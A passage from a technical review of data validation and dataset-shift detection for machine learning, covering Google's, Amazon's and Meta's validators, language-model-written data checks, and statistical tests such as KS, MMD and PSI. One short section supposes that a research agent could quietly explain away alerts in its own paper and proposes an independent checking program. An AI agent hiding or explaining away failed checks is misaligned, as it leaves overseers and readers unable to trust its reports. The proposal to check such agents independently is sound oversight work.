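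Several engineers told Shankar and colleagues that code review and similar practices slow down experiments. Their companies generally reviewed code only when it was going into production, a stage that one-off experiments never reach.

### When an agent runs the checks

An AI agent could remove several of these obstacles. It can respond to alerts at any hour and investigate the hundredth as carefully as the first. It can write a check when no framework provides one, and nobody has to maintain that check after a one-off experiment. It can read every line of the code, which is how the team in Shankar and colleagues' study found its flipped labels. Checks that are too noisy for a production team might therefore suit a research agent.

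Engineers ignored alerts partly because they were tired, but also because they often couldn't tell which ones mattered. An agent without a trustworthy reference has the same difficulty. It can investigate further, for example by retraining without the suspicious rows, but each extra run costs money. Acting on a false alarm can also do more damage than ignoring it. If an agent mistakes a group of unusual users for an error and deletes their clicks, it introduces a fault into a sound experiment. Chen and colleagues warn of a similar risk in programming, where a test that expects the wrong result can lead an agent to make the wrong changes to its code.

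Tests that an agent writes for its own work can also repeat its misunderstandings. If it misreads a label of 1 as "no click", it will probably write a test with the same error. A published baseline score or a schema from the dataset's publisher is safer because it comes from somebody else.

The argument also leaves open who can stop a bad result. In a staged release, someone other than the model's author can often block the release. An agent that runs the experiment, reads the alerts and writes the paper can explain away an alert without readers knowing. A separate program could run a fixed set of checks and attach every failure to the paper, along with the agent's explanation. That program would need good tests of its own, since the existing tests for the two research agents that Xiong and colleagues examined missed about 95% of the artificial faults.

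## Schema and distribution checks at Google, Amazon and Meta

Hand-set limits on data are hard to maintain, especially when the data has thousands of fields. Google, Amazon and Meta have each built a validator, a program that checks data before a model uses it. Each validator can derive many of its limits from earlier data. Google's relies mainly on a schema, Amazon's on a list of constraints, and Meta's on statistics from previous days.

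### Google's validator

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, report that hundreds of product teams at Google used the company's validator to check several petabytes of data a day. Google also released it as an open-source library, TensorFlow Data Validation, which has a 2020 paper of its own by Caveness, Zinkevich and colleagues. On the search site from the earlier example, it would work as follows:

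1. The program computes statistics for every field in a first batch of rows, such as the field's type, how often it is missing, and its most common values.
2. It infers a schema from these statistics. If the "device" field is present in every row and only ever contains "phone", "desktop" or "tablet", the schema makes the field compulsory and lists those three values.
3. When a new batch arrives, the program computes the same statistics and compares them with the schema.
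4. It reports each mismatch as an anomaly and suggests a change to the schema that would make the batch valid.
5. An engineer either fixes the data or accepts the change.

Suppose "television" appears as a device in 1% of today's rows. If the site has just started showing ads on televisions, the engineer should add the value to the schema. If a faulty program is mislabelling tablets, she should fix the program and leave the schema alone. The statistics look the same in both cases, so the engineer has to make this decision herself. Teams keep the schema alongside their code, so colleagues can review each change and later find out who made it.

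The inferred schema is a first guess. If it comes from a quiet Sunday's batch, it may omit some legitimate devices and reject valid rows on Monday. It may also be too loose, because a list of allowed values doesn't specify how common each one should be. If the share of phones fell from 50% to 5% overnight, every row would still satisfy the schema.

### The largest change in any share

To catch such changes, Google's validator compares how often each value occurs in two batches. If p_i is the share of value i in the first batch and q_i its share in the second, the distance between the batches is the largest difference for any value:

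d(p, q) = max over i of |p_i − q_i|

| Device | Last week (p) | This week (q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Desktop | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Tablet | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Here the distance is 0.07, from the fall in the desktop share. This would trigger an alert if the limit were 0.05, but not if it were 0.10. The limit is easy to interpret, since 0.05 means no device's share may move by more than five percentage points.

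A significance test doesn't have this property, because its result also depends on the number of rows. In the earlier case of a million rows a day, where the share from phones moved from 50.0% to 50.2%, the usual test divides the difference by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

z = 0.002 / √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000,000) ≈ 2.8

A z above about 1.96 is significant at the common 5% level. With ten million rows in each batch, z would be about 8.9, and with ten thousand it would be 0.28, but the distance is 0.002 in all three cases.

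The distance can miss some changes too. If a country that supplies 0.4% of the rows disappears from the data, no share needs to move by more than 0.004, so a limit of 0.01 would not catch the loss. The distance can also be small when a change is spread over many values. If a field has 200 equally common values, and a fault removes half of them while the other half double in frequency, half of all rows have a different value but the distance is only 0.005.

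It also works poorly on small batches, where chance moves the shares a lot. With 100 rows in each batch, the difference between two shares of about 50% has a standard deviation of about seven points, as large as the fall in the desktop share in the table. This rarely affects Google, but many research datasets have test sets or subgroups that small.

### Skew and synthetic rows

The validator distinguishes three kinds of training/serving skew. One is feature skew, in which the same example has different feature values in training and in live serving. The validator finds it by comparing logged features exactly, as described earlier.

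Distribution skew is a difference between the two sets of data as a whole. For example, the training code might sample too few rows from phones, even though every row it does sample is correct. Comparing how often each value appears in the two sets can reveal this.

Scoring/serving skew arises when a model scores more items than users see. If a search site scores 100 ads for a query and shows three, only those three can receive clicks and become training examples. The next model therefore trains only on ads that the previous model ranked highest, but it still has to score all 100.

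The validator can also use the schema to test the training code. It generates random rows that satisfy the schema and runs the code on them. Suppose the code takes the logarithm of an ad's price, but the schema requires only that the price be a number. Some of the random rows will probably have a price of zero or less, for which the logarithm is undefined, and the code will crash or produce an invalid value. The team then has to decide whether the code should handle such prices or the schema should forbid them. Random rows don't have realistic relations between their fields, so this test can't show whether a model learns anything useful.

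Zinkevich and colleagues report that the validator caught errors early, led to better models and saved engineers debugging time. This evidence comes from the company's own use of the tool, so it shows that the checks find real faults but not how many they miss.

### Amazon's unit tests for data

With Amazon's Deequ, an open-source library released in 2018, engineers write their assumptions about data much as they would write unit tests for code. Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues, in *Deequ*, give the example of a model that predicts clicks on movie trailers. One constraint requires a trailer's length to be a whole number from 30 to 300 seconds:

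`.isContainedIn("trailer_duration", 30 to 300)`

This would catch a program that started recording lengths in milliseconds, or one that filled in missing lengths with zero. Other constraints require that the genre is never missing and is always one that appeared in the training data, or that the data doesn't contain more distinct movies than the service offers. If a constraint fails, the pipeline can stop and alert an engineer.

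Deequ determines which statistics the constraints need and computes them together, to avoid reading a large dataset many times. It can also validate a growing dataset incrementally, according to *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018). Some datasets have billions of rows, so the earlier warning about significance tests applies here too. In the trailer example, the engineer compares genre shares with a G-test, which is closely related to the chi-squared test and would reject harmless changes at that scale. But she supplies the comparison function herself, so she could use the largest difference in any genre's share instead.

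Writing constraints for hundreds of columns takes a long time, so Deequ can also profile a sample of the data and suggest some. These suggestions have the same weakness as Google's inferred schema, because they describe what happened to be in the sample. A new genre would fail the trailer test even if the label were correct. For quantities that vary with the season, engineers can plug in a program that sets limits from past measurements.

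### Meta's silenced alerts

Meta already had schema and constraint checks when it started to build another validator. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) explains why those checks weren't enough. Meta retrains its models on new data every few hours or days, often before anyone can fix a bug in that data. The examples held out to test the new model usually have the same fault, so the model still passes the test. Shankar, who also led the interview study in the previous section, worked on the new validator during an internship at Meta.

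The damage can then continue after engineers fix the bug. If a new version of the Facebook app has no sound, a model that ranks posts gets wrong values for audio features, and its predictions get worse. The model then retrains on those values and adapts to them. When engineers repair the sound, the correct values no longer match what the model has learned, and its performance falls again.

Meta first encouraged engineers to set alerts on completeness, the share of rows in which a feature has a value. If a feature's completeness fell by more than 30%, the engineer on call received a notification. False alarms were so frequent that engineers silenced the alerts. Some got better results by tuning the threshold for their own data, but this took months and the best value differed greatly between datasets. They eventually abandoned the method.

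Part of the problem was that a single threshold doesn't suit every feature. The new system stores a summary of each day's data, which the researchers call a partition summary, and compares today's summary with those of previous days. The simplest version computes a range for each statistic Q from the past week:

normal range = mean of Q over the last 7 days ± z × standard deviation of Q over the same days

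Suppose a feature was present in 94% of rows on average last week, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. With z = 3, its normal range is 88% to 100%, so a fall to 85% would trigger an alert. The old rule would have allowed a fall to 66% before triggering one. Another feature might average 40%, with a standard deviation of ten points because people mostly use it on weekdays. If it falls to 25% on a Saturday, the old rule raises a false alarm, but the new rule doesn't because 25% is within the normal range of 10% to 70%.

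Rolling ranges still produce too many alerts when there are many features. The Instagram datasets that Meta used in its evaluation had at least 20,000 features each. If each feature followed a bell curve, about 54 would fall more than three standard deviations from their mean on an ordinary day. Many features are also closely related. A data scientist might create separate features for watching a video for one, two and five seconds, and one fault would set off an alert for each.

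Meta's GATE first groups features whose statistics tend to rise and fall together. For each feature, it computes six daily statistics: completeness, mean, standard deviation, number of distinct values, share of the most common value, and how far the distribution has moved since the day before. It measures how many standard deviations each statistic is from its recent average, ignoring direction, and averages these distances within each group. This produces one list of numbers per day, with six numbers for every group. GATE then measures how far today's list is from those of the most similar earlier days, excluding days known to be bad, and raises an alert if the distance is unusually large.

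An engineer can then look up which groups changed most. In one case, the performance of a model with more than 10,000 features had dropped, and nobody had found the cause after several days. Most of the features had at least one unusual statistic, so listing them didn't help. Many features in the most unusual group concerned audio, which pointed to a bug with sound.

### The test on Instagram data

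Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on data from two Instagram systems that predict clicks on recommended media. According to their shorter conference paper, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), one dataset ran from June 5 to July 5, 2022, and the other from July 15 to August 15. A day counted as a failure if the model's error on live predictions rose too far above its weekly average, if its predicted probabilities were too inaccurate, or if clicks fell too sharply. The researchers set three levels of severity, and a Meta engineer checked that the failures needed fixing.

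They set each method's threshold so that it caught 90% of the failures, then measured its precision, the share of alerts that were correct. GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of an earlier method on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second. The paper's headline figure of 2.1 is the average of these two. The earlier method also compares daily statistics, but it doesn't group related features or adjust each statistic for its recent history.

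The improvement is less certain than it looks from these figures. At the strictest level, only about five of the roughly 30 days in the first dataset (17%) were failures, and a method had to catch all five to reach 90%. One unusual day could have changed the result a lot. The researchers also set each threshold knowing which days had failed, whereas an engineer has to choose one in advance. In the second dataset, between 44% and 59% of days were failures, so even an alert every day would often have been right. On that dataset, GATE scored about 10% below the earlier method on a measure that covers all thresholds.

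Grouping features can also hide bugs. Meta's engineers said that a bug typically breaks a single feature, and one broken feature in a group of 100 barely changes the group's average. Meta can accept this because its models usually perform well despite one bad feature among thousands, and it only wants to stop a release when performance would suffer. GATE also needed at least a week of data before its alerts were meaningful. The researchers suggest that a simple completeness alert may be better during that first week and for systems with only a few features.

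### Constraints written by language models

Language models can now write many of the constraints that engineers used to write by hand. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues, 2026) compared six tools based on public documentation and found that two commercial products, Informatica and Ataccama, used language models to create rules. None used a language model to judge the data directly. *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) adds Soda and Great Expectations to the tools that use language models to help with rules, but describes the models as not yet reliable enough to turn requirements into working checks without manual effort.

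Having a model write rules takes less computation than having it read every row, and it keeps most of the data private. The rules also give the same result every time. Some systems have the model describe a rule before any code is written. The system in *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) drafts a "rule card" that names the columns involved and outlines the logic, for example that a state must follow the format of US state codes.

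Another approach starts from a row that has already caused a failure. Glock, Wöß and colleagues (2026), in *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, gave such rows to three language models and asked them for rules in the format of Great Expectations, an open-source tool similar to Deequ. Their system discards rules that don't run or don't catch the original error. It then tests the rest on separate data and keeps a small set that catches as many errors as possible without flagging correct rows.

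The final sets had between 2 and 136 rules, and on four of the five datasets they caught at least half of the faulty rows with no false alarms. The models did best on values with unwanted extra text, such as a postcode followed by a district name, and worst on contradictions between columns. In Austria, for example, postcode 4232 covers nine municipalities, so a rule has to specify which combinations are valid. Results were also much worse when the models had to find the error themselves, as an unsupervised research agent usually would, than when they were given its type and column.

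*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) derives its constraints from the program that will use the data. It illustrates this with an invented booking company. One program emails customers who have completed a trip, so it crashes if a completed booking has no email address. Another divides revenue by its standard deviation, which fails if every booking in a batch has the same revenue. Deequ's suggested constraints miss both problems because neither is visible in the sample. They also reject a rare but valid customer category that the programs can handle.

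PrismaDV first uses a language model to identify the columns a program reads and the lines of code that use them. The model then lists the assumptions behind those lines, such as "completed bookings have an email address", and turns them into Deequ constraints. The system removes any constraint that doesn't run or that fails on the sample. A later demonstration paper by the same researchers, *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), adds a screen where people can edit the assumptions in plain English. For example, if the model lists three possible booking statuses but omits "pending", an engineer can add it and the system rewrites the constraint.

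Chen and colleagues tested PrismaDV on 60 programs and 125 damaged batches of data. They paired each program with 25 batches, for a total of 1,500 decisions about whether a batch was safe for a program. The correct answer was "safe" in 827 cases and "unsafe" in 673.

| Method | False alarms (of 827) | Missed faults (of 673) | F1 for finding unsafe batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ's suggested constraints | 693 | 113 | 58% |
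| TensorFlow Data Validation's inferred schema | 475 | 217 | 57% |
| A general programming agent with GPT-5 | 648 | 51 | 64% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 | 64% |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 | 140 | 72% |

F1 combines precision with recall, the share of unsafe batches that a method catches. The F1 scores in the last column are calculated from the counts in the other two columns, and they differ from the published scores. The paper reports an F1 of 77.4% for detecting faulty batches with PrismaDV and GPT-5, 26 points ahead of the best competitor, but the published scores match the counts only if the aim is to identify safe batches. For finding unsafe batches, the GPT-5 version ties with the programming agent, and rejecting every batch would score 62%. PrismaDV still has a clear advantage in false alarms, and the version with Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best balance.

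Every batch in the test had some damage, and a "safe" batch was one whose damage didn't affect the program being tested. When Deequ raised a false alarm by rejecting a safe batch, it had often found a real but harmless error. The figure of 693 therefore doesn't mean that Deequ would reject 84% of clean data. The errors were artificial, and a language model wrote the programs and people checked them, so results on real pipelines could differ. The language models in the test date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

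It is unclear which part of PrismaDV explains its better results. Leaving out the step that traces columns through the code lowered its published score by only 0.5 points, and leaving out the written assumptions lowered it by 0.2. Removing constraints that fail on the sample may matter more, because the simpler language model methods often found the right constraint but added others that didn't hold.

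### Using these checks on one experiment

The exact comparison for feature skew works without any history, so it can be used directly in one-off research experiments. The researcher, or a research agent, runs the same raw rows through the code that prepares data for training and the code that prepares it for evaluation, then compares every value just before it reaches the model. Suppose the training code replaces a missing price with the average price, while the evaluation code replaces it with zero. Both programs run normally, but the comparison finds the difference in the first row without a price.

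The sample should include rows with missing values and rare categories, because a small random sample may contain neither. The researcher has to switch off deliberate random changes, such as the cropping of training images, and allow for tiny rounding differences. Comparing the baseline's input data with the new method's is also useful, because it would expose a baseline that had read a truncated file. A fault that both sides share will not show up in any of these comparisons.

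Google's method of testing code on random rows also suits research code. Chen and colleagues point out that many companies can't run their programs repeatedly on invented data, because a run might email customers or change another system. Most research code only writes results to a disk, so it rarely has this problem.

Inferring a schema is less useful, because the researcher often has only one dataset. That dataset will pass a check against a schema inferred from it, even when a column is wrong. PrismaDV has this problem too, because it deletes any constraint that the sample violates. In a one-off experiment, those deleted constraints may be the most interesting output. If the code assumes that all prices are positive and 3% of them are not, somebody should look at those rows before the system discards the constraint.

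Drift checks need an earlier batch for comparison, but the official split between training and test data that many public datasets provide can partly replace it. If the dataset's creators split the rows at random, each value should be about equally common in both parts, and a large difference suggests a damaged download or a filtering mistake. But some creators split their data by date or by hospital to make the test harder, so a difference may be intended. The comparison would also miss a fault that affected the whole dataset before the split, because both parts would look alike.

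The dataset's documentation can supply other figures, such as the number of rows, the number in each class, or the code for a missing value. These figures are independent of the researcher, but they usually cover only a few fields and may describe an older version of the data. Removing duplicates changes the row count, so the researcher needs to compare the data with the published figures before making her own changes.

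The third substitute is an earlier run of the same experiment. The program can save a summary of the data after each preparation step and compare it with the next run's summary. If an edit meant to change only the model also removes 8% of the rows, the comparison will show it. This method can't check the first run, and it will miss a fault present from the start because the fault will appear in every summary.

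GATE has no good equivalent here, since it needs at least a week of daily batches and used about a month of data to group the features. A simpler version of the idea can work for a large dataset stored in many files. If its creators shuffled the rows before splitting them into files, the files should have similar statistics, and a truncated or corrupted file should stand out. For research, it is better to examine each feature separately than to average over groups as Meta does, because a single feature that leaks the answer can produce the whole result.

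## How well statistical tests detect dataset shift

Comparing the share of each value works for a field such as "device", but not for photographs or for rows whose fields depend on one another. It also doesn't show how large a difference chance alone could produce. The general task, which statisticians call the two-sample problem, is to take a sample of n rows from a distribution p and a sample of m rows from a distribution q, and decide from the rows alone whether p = q.

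A test computes a statistic, a number that tends to grow as the samples differ more. It then computes a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if p = q, and reports a shift if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%. A permutation test finds the p-value by repeatedly shuffling the pooled rows, splitting them into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputing the statistic. If T out of B shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the original one, the p-value is (T + 1) / (B + 1).

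### Five statistics

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one numerical feature at a time. Let F_p(z) be the share of the first sample with a value of z or less, and F_q(z) the same share of the second sample. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

If 30% of last week's ads cost a dollar or less and 42% of this week's do, the gap at one dollar is 0.12. Z is the largest such gap at any price. A dataset with K features needs K of these tests, which raises the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance level α by K, so the tests report a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K.

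For categories, the chi-squared test compares counts:

X² = sum of (O − E)² / E

Here O is the number of rows with a given value in one dataset, and E is the number expected if that value made up the same share of rows in both datasets. The sum covers every value in both datasets.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a measure of similarity between two rows, often κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ is usually the median distance between rows. The statistic is

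MMD² = average κ within the first sample + average κ within the second − 2 × average κ between the samples

If p = q, a row is on average as similar to rows in the other sample as to rows in its own, and the result is close to zero. The calculation compares every pair of rows, so it is slow for large samples.

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell the two datasets apart. The tester labels each row with the dataset it came from, trains the model on half of the rows and measures its accuracy on the rest. If each dataset supplies the same number of rows and p = q, no model can do better than 50% except by luck. An accuracy of about 60% on 100 held-out rows would be significant, as would about 51% on 10,000.

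The population stability index (PSI) is common in credit scoring. It divides a feature into bins and compares the share of rows in each:

PSI = sum over bins of (p_i − q_i) × ln(p_i / q_i)

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 indicates a very slight change and one above 0.2 a significant change. Some users set the upper threshold at 0.25. For the device shares in the previous section, where desktops fell from 40% to 33%, the PSI is about 0.02. Like the distance in Google's validator, PSI measures how large a change is, and teams normally use it without a p-value.

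### A comparison on altered images

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared all of these methods except PSI on two collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The researchers altered the test images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating and zooming, removing images of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. The researchers repeated every test on five random splits of the data, with between 10 and 10,000 test images.

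An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so testing each pixel separately requires a very strict Bonferroni threshold. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also tried reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. One method used a classifier already trained to recognize the ten digits or objects. The classifier outputs ten probabilities per image, and a KS test can compare the distribution of each between the two datasets. The table shows the share of shifts that some of the methods detected.

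| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on an existing classifier's probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| KS on raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| MMD on the output of an untrained network | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Chi-squared on the classifier's predicted classes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

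The existing classifier detected shifts best overall, and a team with a model in use already has one. It still missed more than half of the shifts with 100 images. These averages depend on the mix of shifts the researchers chose. With 10,000 images, the classifier caught every large shift but only 54% of the small ones, and it detected the faintest noise in 3 of 30 tests. With 100 images, it caught 25% of the shifts that altered only 10% of the images.

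The figures appear sound. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, reproduced three of the methods, and its results differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05 on average.

### Stronger classifiers and medical images

The ranking of the methods has held up less well. In *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) reran the benchmark with software that automatically tries many kinds of model. They trained it to separate the two datasets, then compared its average score on held-out rows from each. With raw pixels and 10,000 images, this method detected 87% of the shifts, against 79% for the best method in the original study. Most of the gain over the original domain classifier came from the better model search, since the new method still detected 86% when the researchers used only the model's yes-or-no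 answers instead of its scores. With 1,000 images or fewer, it was generally no better than testing an existing classifier's outputs.

Kübler and colleagues also found that tests on those outputs can miss noise in the images. Their method caught the faintest noise in 80% of tests on raw pixels but only 3% of tests on the existing classifier's probabilities, with 10,000 images in each. A classifier that recognizes digits well has learned to ignore specks, so its outputs barely change. This insensitivity is useful for a team that only cares about this classifier, but a researcher who wants to find damaged images would also need to test the pixels.

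Domain classifiers have done particularly well on medical images. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) used about 130,000 photographs of the retina to simulate changes in the patient population and image quality. With 100 test images, a domain classifier detected the shift in every test when the new data contained only images of the lowest accepted quality. A version of MMD with a trained similarity measure detected it in 22% of tests. When the new data contained only images from women, the detection rates were 78% and 6%, respectively.

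These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because "100 images" counts only the images in the final test. Koch and colleagues had already trained the domain classifier on thousands of images from both the original and the shifted data, whereas Rabanser and colleagues had to train theirs on half of the sample. When the domain classifier was trained on only 1% of the training images, its success rate on image quality fell to 72%. A hospital that has collected new images for a year could train such a classifier, but a researcher with 200 new images could not.

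No single kind of test catches every shift in medical images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared tests on a diagnostic model's outputs with MMD on general image features. The output tests were better at detecting changes in how common a disease was. But they caught fewer than 5% of changes in the balance of men and women in chest X-rays and, with 250 exams, only 25% of scanner changes in mammograms. MMD caught at least 80% of those scanner changes, whichever trained network supplied the features.

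Roschewitz and colleagues then ran both kinds of test together, with a Bonferroni correction. With 1,000 images, the combination caught nearly every type of shift more than 80% of the time, and the false alarm rate mostly stayed near 5%. They also used the tests to identify the cause of a shift. If the image features differ, the program estimates how common the disease is in the new data and resamples the old data to match. If the difference then disappears, a change in the disease rate explains it; otherwise, something about the images or patients has changed. With 1,000 images, this method correctly identified a change in disease rate 95% of the time on average.

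### False alarms add up

False alarms accumulate quickly when a monitor tests many features every day. With 14 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

or about 15 days out of 30. If the features are related, their false alarms tend to fall on the same days, so there are fewer bad days with more alarms on each.

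The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each feature to 0.05 / 14 ≈ 0.0036, which reduces false alarms to about 1.5 days a month. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a month below 5% requires a level of 0.05 / 420 ≈ 0.00012. In the z-test from the previous section, these levels raise the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.9 and 3.85, so a shift has to be about 1.5 and 2 times as large, respectively, for the test to be as likely to detect it as before.

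PSI has a different weakness, which is that its usual threshold ignores the size of the batch. When p_i and q_i are close, ln(p_i / q_i) is approximately (p_i − q_i) / p_i, so

PSI ≈ sum over bins of (p_i − q_i)² / p_i

Suppose nothing has changed, and the true share of rows in bin i is π_i in both datasets. The observed shares still differ by chance, and the average squared difference is π_i(1 − π_i)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by π_i and adding up the bins gives

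average PSI with no drift ≈ (number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, a daily batch of 50 rows and a very large reference dataset, the population stability index (PSI) of an unchanged feature averages 9/50 = 0.18, just below the usual threshold of 0.2. A single unchanged feature would exceed the threshold on about a third of days, and with 14 independent features, at least one would do so almost every day. With 10,000 rows, the average falls to 0.0009, and plainly real changes can stay below the same threshold. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) also describes how the PSI value that should count as significant falls as the sample size grows and rises with the number of bins.

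In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms in a 30-day simulation with no added drift. Each day, Singh ran five detectors on a batch drawn from a census dataset with 14 features. With batches of 50 rows, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days, as the formula predicts. The average fell to 29 days with 100 rows, 12.2 with 150 and 1.6 with 200.

For 100 rows, the approximation gives only about seven days, so something else must also be causing alarms, probably rare values. A bin that should hold 2% of the rows will be empty in about 13% of batches of 100. The logarithm is then infinite, so software usually replaces the zero with a tiny share. If that share is 0.0001, this one bin adds about 0.11 to the PSI, more than half of the threshold.

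Singh's other results are harder to trust. The paper credits the Bonferroni correction with substantially reducing false alarms, but its tables give identical counts with and without the correction at every batch size. The corrected significance level is listed as 0.007, which would be right for seven features, not 14. Without correction, the KS test raised an alarm on 0 to 0.4 days out of 30, although the arithmetic above gives about 15. Features with few distinct values make the KS test more conservative, but probably not by that much. Even MMD, which runs one test a day, should raise about 1.5 false alarms a month but averaged 0.4 or fewer. The code may have combined the features in a way the listed settings don't show. Until someone explains the gap, these counts are poor evidence that the KS test is safe for daily monitoring.

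Real tables can also contain columns that guarantee an alarm. Pullu and colleagues tested five methods on a Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows, after adding artificial labels whose relation to the data changed partway through. Three of the methods raised an alarm nearly everywhere, including before the change. The researchers attributed the KS test's alarms to columns that resemble ID numbers. If IDs increase over time, the first 10,000 rows and a later batch have completely different values, so the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is close to 1 even when nothing of interest has changed.

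A faster form of MMD did much better after the researchers set its threshold on data from before the change. It detected 80.4% of the strong changes with a false alarm rate of 3.2%, although that rate was measured partly on the data used to set the threshold. No method reliably detected the weak changes, which altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

Detectors can be hard to compare when their false alarm rates differ, because one that always raises an alarm never misses a shift. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) therefore tuned each detector to try to eliminate false alarms on unchanged data, then tested it on separate data. DDM and EDDM, two established detectors that monitor a model's error rate, still raised false alarms at every setting. Page–Hinkley, another error-based detector, reached zero false alarms only at a setting that missed every case of one of the two kinds of concept shift.

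Oda's detector had no false alarms in 40 runs and no misses. However, it was tested on Oda's own benchmark, and with only 40 runs the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. The detector also needs labels. When they arrived 1,000 or 2,000 rows late, it detected concept shift exactly that many rows later.

### Harmful and harmless shift

A test can correctly detect a shift that is harmless. Rabanser and colleagues demonstrated this with COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They trained a classifier on views from one half of the circle and tested it on views from the other half. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views.

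To judge whether a shift is harmful, the researchers proposed labelling only the new images that the domain classifier is most confident about. If the original model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this meant labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the images.

The same study reported a shift between MNIST's own training and test images, which most researchers treat as a random split. The images that stood out were often sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but judging by the labelled images, the difference seemed harmless.

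In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. They used prior-fitted networks (PFNs), models that read a labelled table and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They collected 14 shifts and counted one as harmful if the model's accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. On one census dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of 15 existing detectors raised an alarm in every trial.

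Their new detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new rows while staying correct on familiar, labelled rows. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict and the error on the familiar rows stays high. If the new rows are different, the model can achieve both, so an unusually low error on the familiar rows indicates a shift. The table gives averages over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts, calculated from the published results.

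| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| KS on the model's probabilities | 88% | 47% |
| The model's confidence in its predictions | 95% | 45% |
| CALD with the model TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with the model TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

MMD detects the harmful shifts mostly because it flags everything. CALD with TabICL has the best balance in this table, but it is only somewhat better than monitoring the model's confidence, and CALD with TabPFN is worse than monitoring confidence. The researchers also chose CALD's learning rate separately for each shift, using data they knew had shifted, though they report that a fixed rate gives similar average results.

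Without labels, a test can't always show whether a shift lowers a model's accuracy. Accuracy falls when more rows land where the model makes mistakes, and unlabelled rows don't show where that is. Two shifts can move the same number of rows equally far, but only one may lower accuracy because it moves them into an area where the model is unreliable.

Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the model. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector for images altered to fool a classifier. Its example of a harmless shift is the move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by 12.4 points on CIFAR-10.1, and the shift counted as harmful. *USAD* proposes testing whether two datasets are close enough instead of exactly equal, which avoids alarms over tiny differences. Someone still has to decide how close is enough, and the CIFAR-10.1 example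 shows that the right threshold for one model may be wrong for another.

Pullu and colleagues measured how often tests miss concept shift, which can be very harmful. They used artificial data in which the relationship between inputs and labels changed but the distribution of the inputs did not. Tests that checked each input feature separately missed the shift in four of the five types of data, and detected it in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the data was generated. Most of the tests that compared inputs and labels together detected the shift in all five. In Oda's comparison, a domain classifier given only the inputs missed every concept shift.

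### Testing the data of a single experiment

A researcher with one dataset can use these tests to compare training and test data, as described in the previous section. She has to account for testing many features, though not for repeated testing over time, so she needs the Bonferroni correction or a single test of all the features together. She should first remove row numbers, dates and IDs, since these can distinguish the training data from the test data even when nothing is wrong. If the data contain several images of one patient, the permutation test has to keep them together when it shuffles, as Roschewitz and colleagues did, or it will raise too many false alarms.

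A domain classifier is often the most useful choice when there are enough rows to train it, because it also shows which rows differ. Rabanser and colleagues found the sixes this way. With only 100 test rows, passing any of these tests is weak evidence that the data has not shifted. The researcher can check how weak by introducing a fault, such as deleting a tenth of one class, and seeing whether the test detects it.

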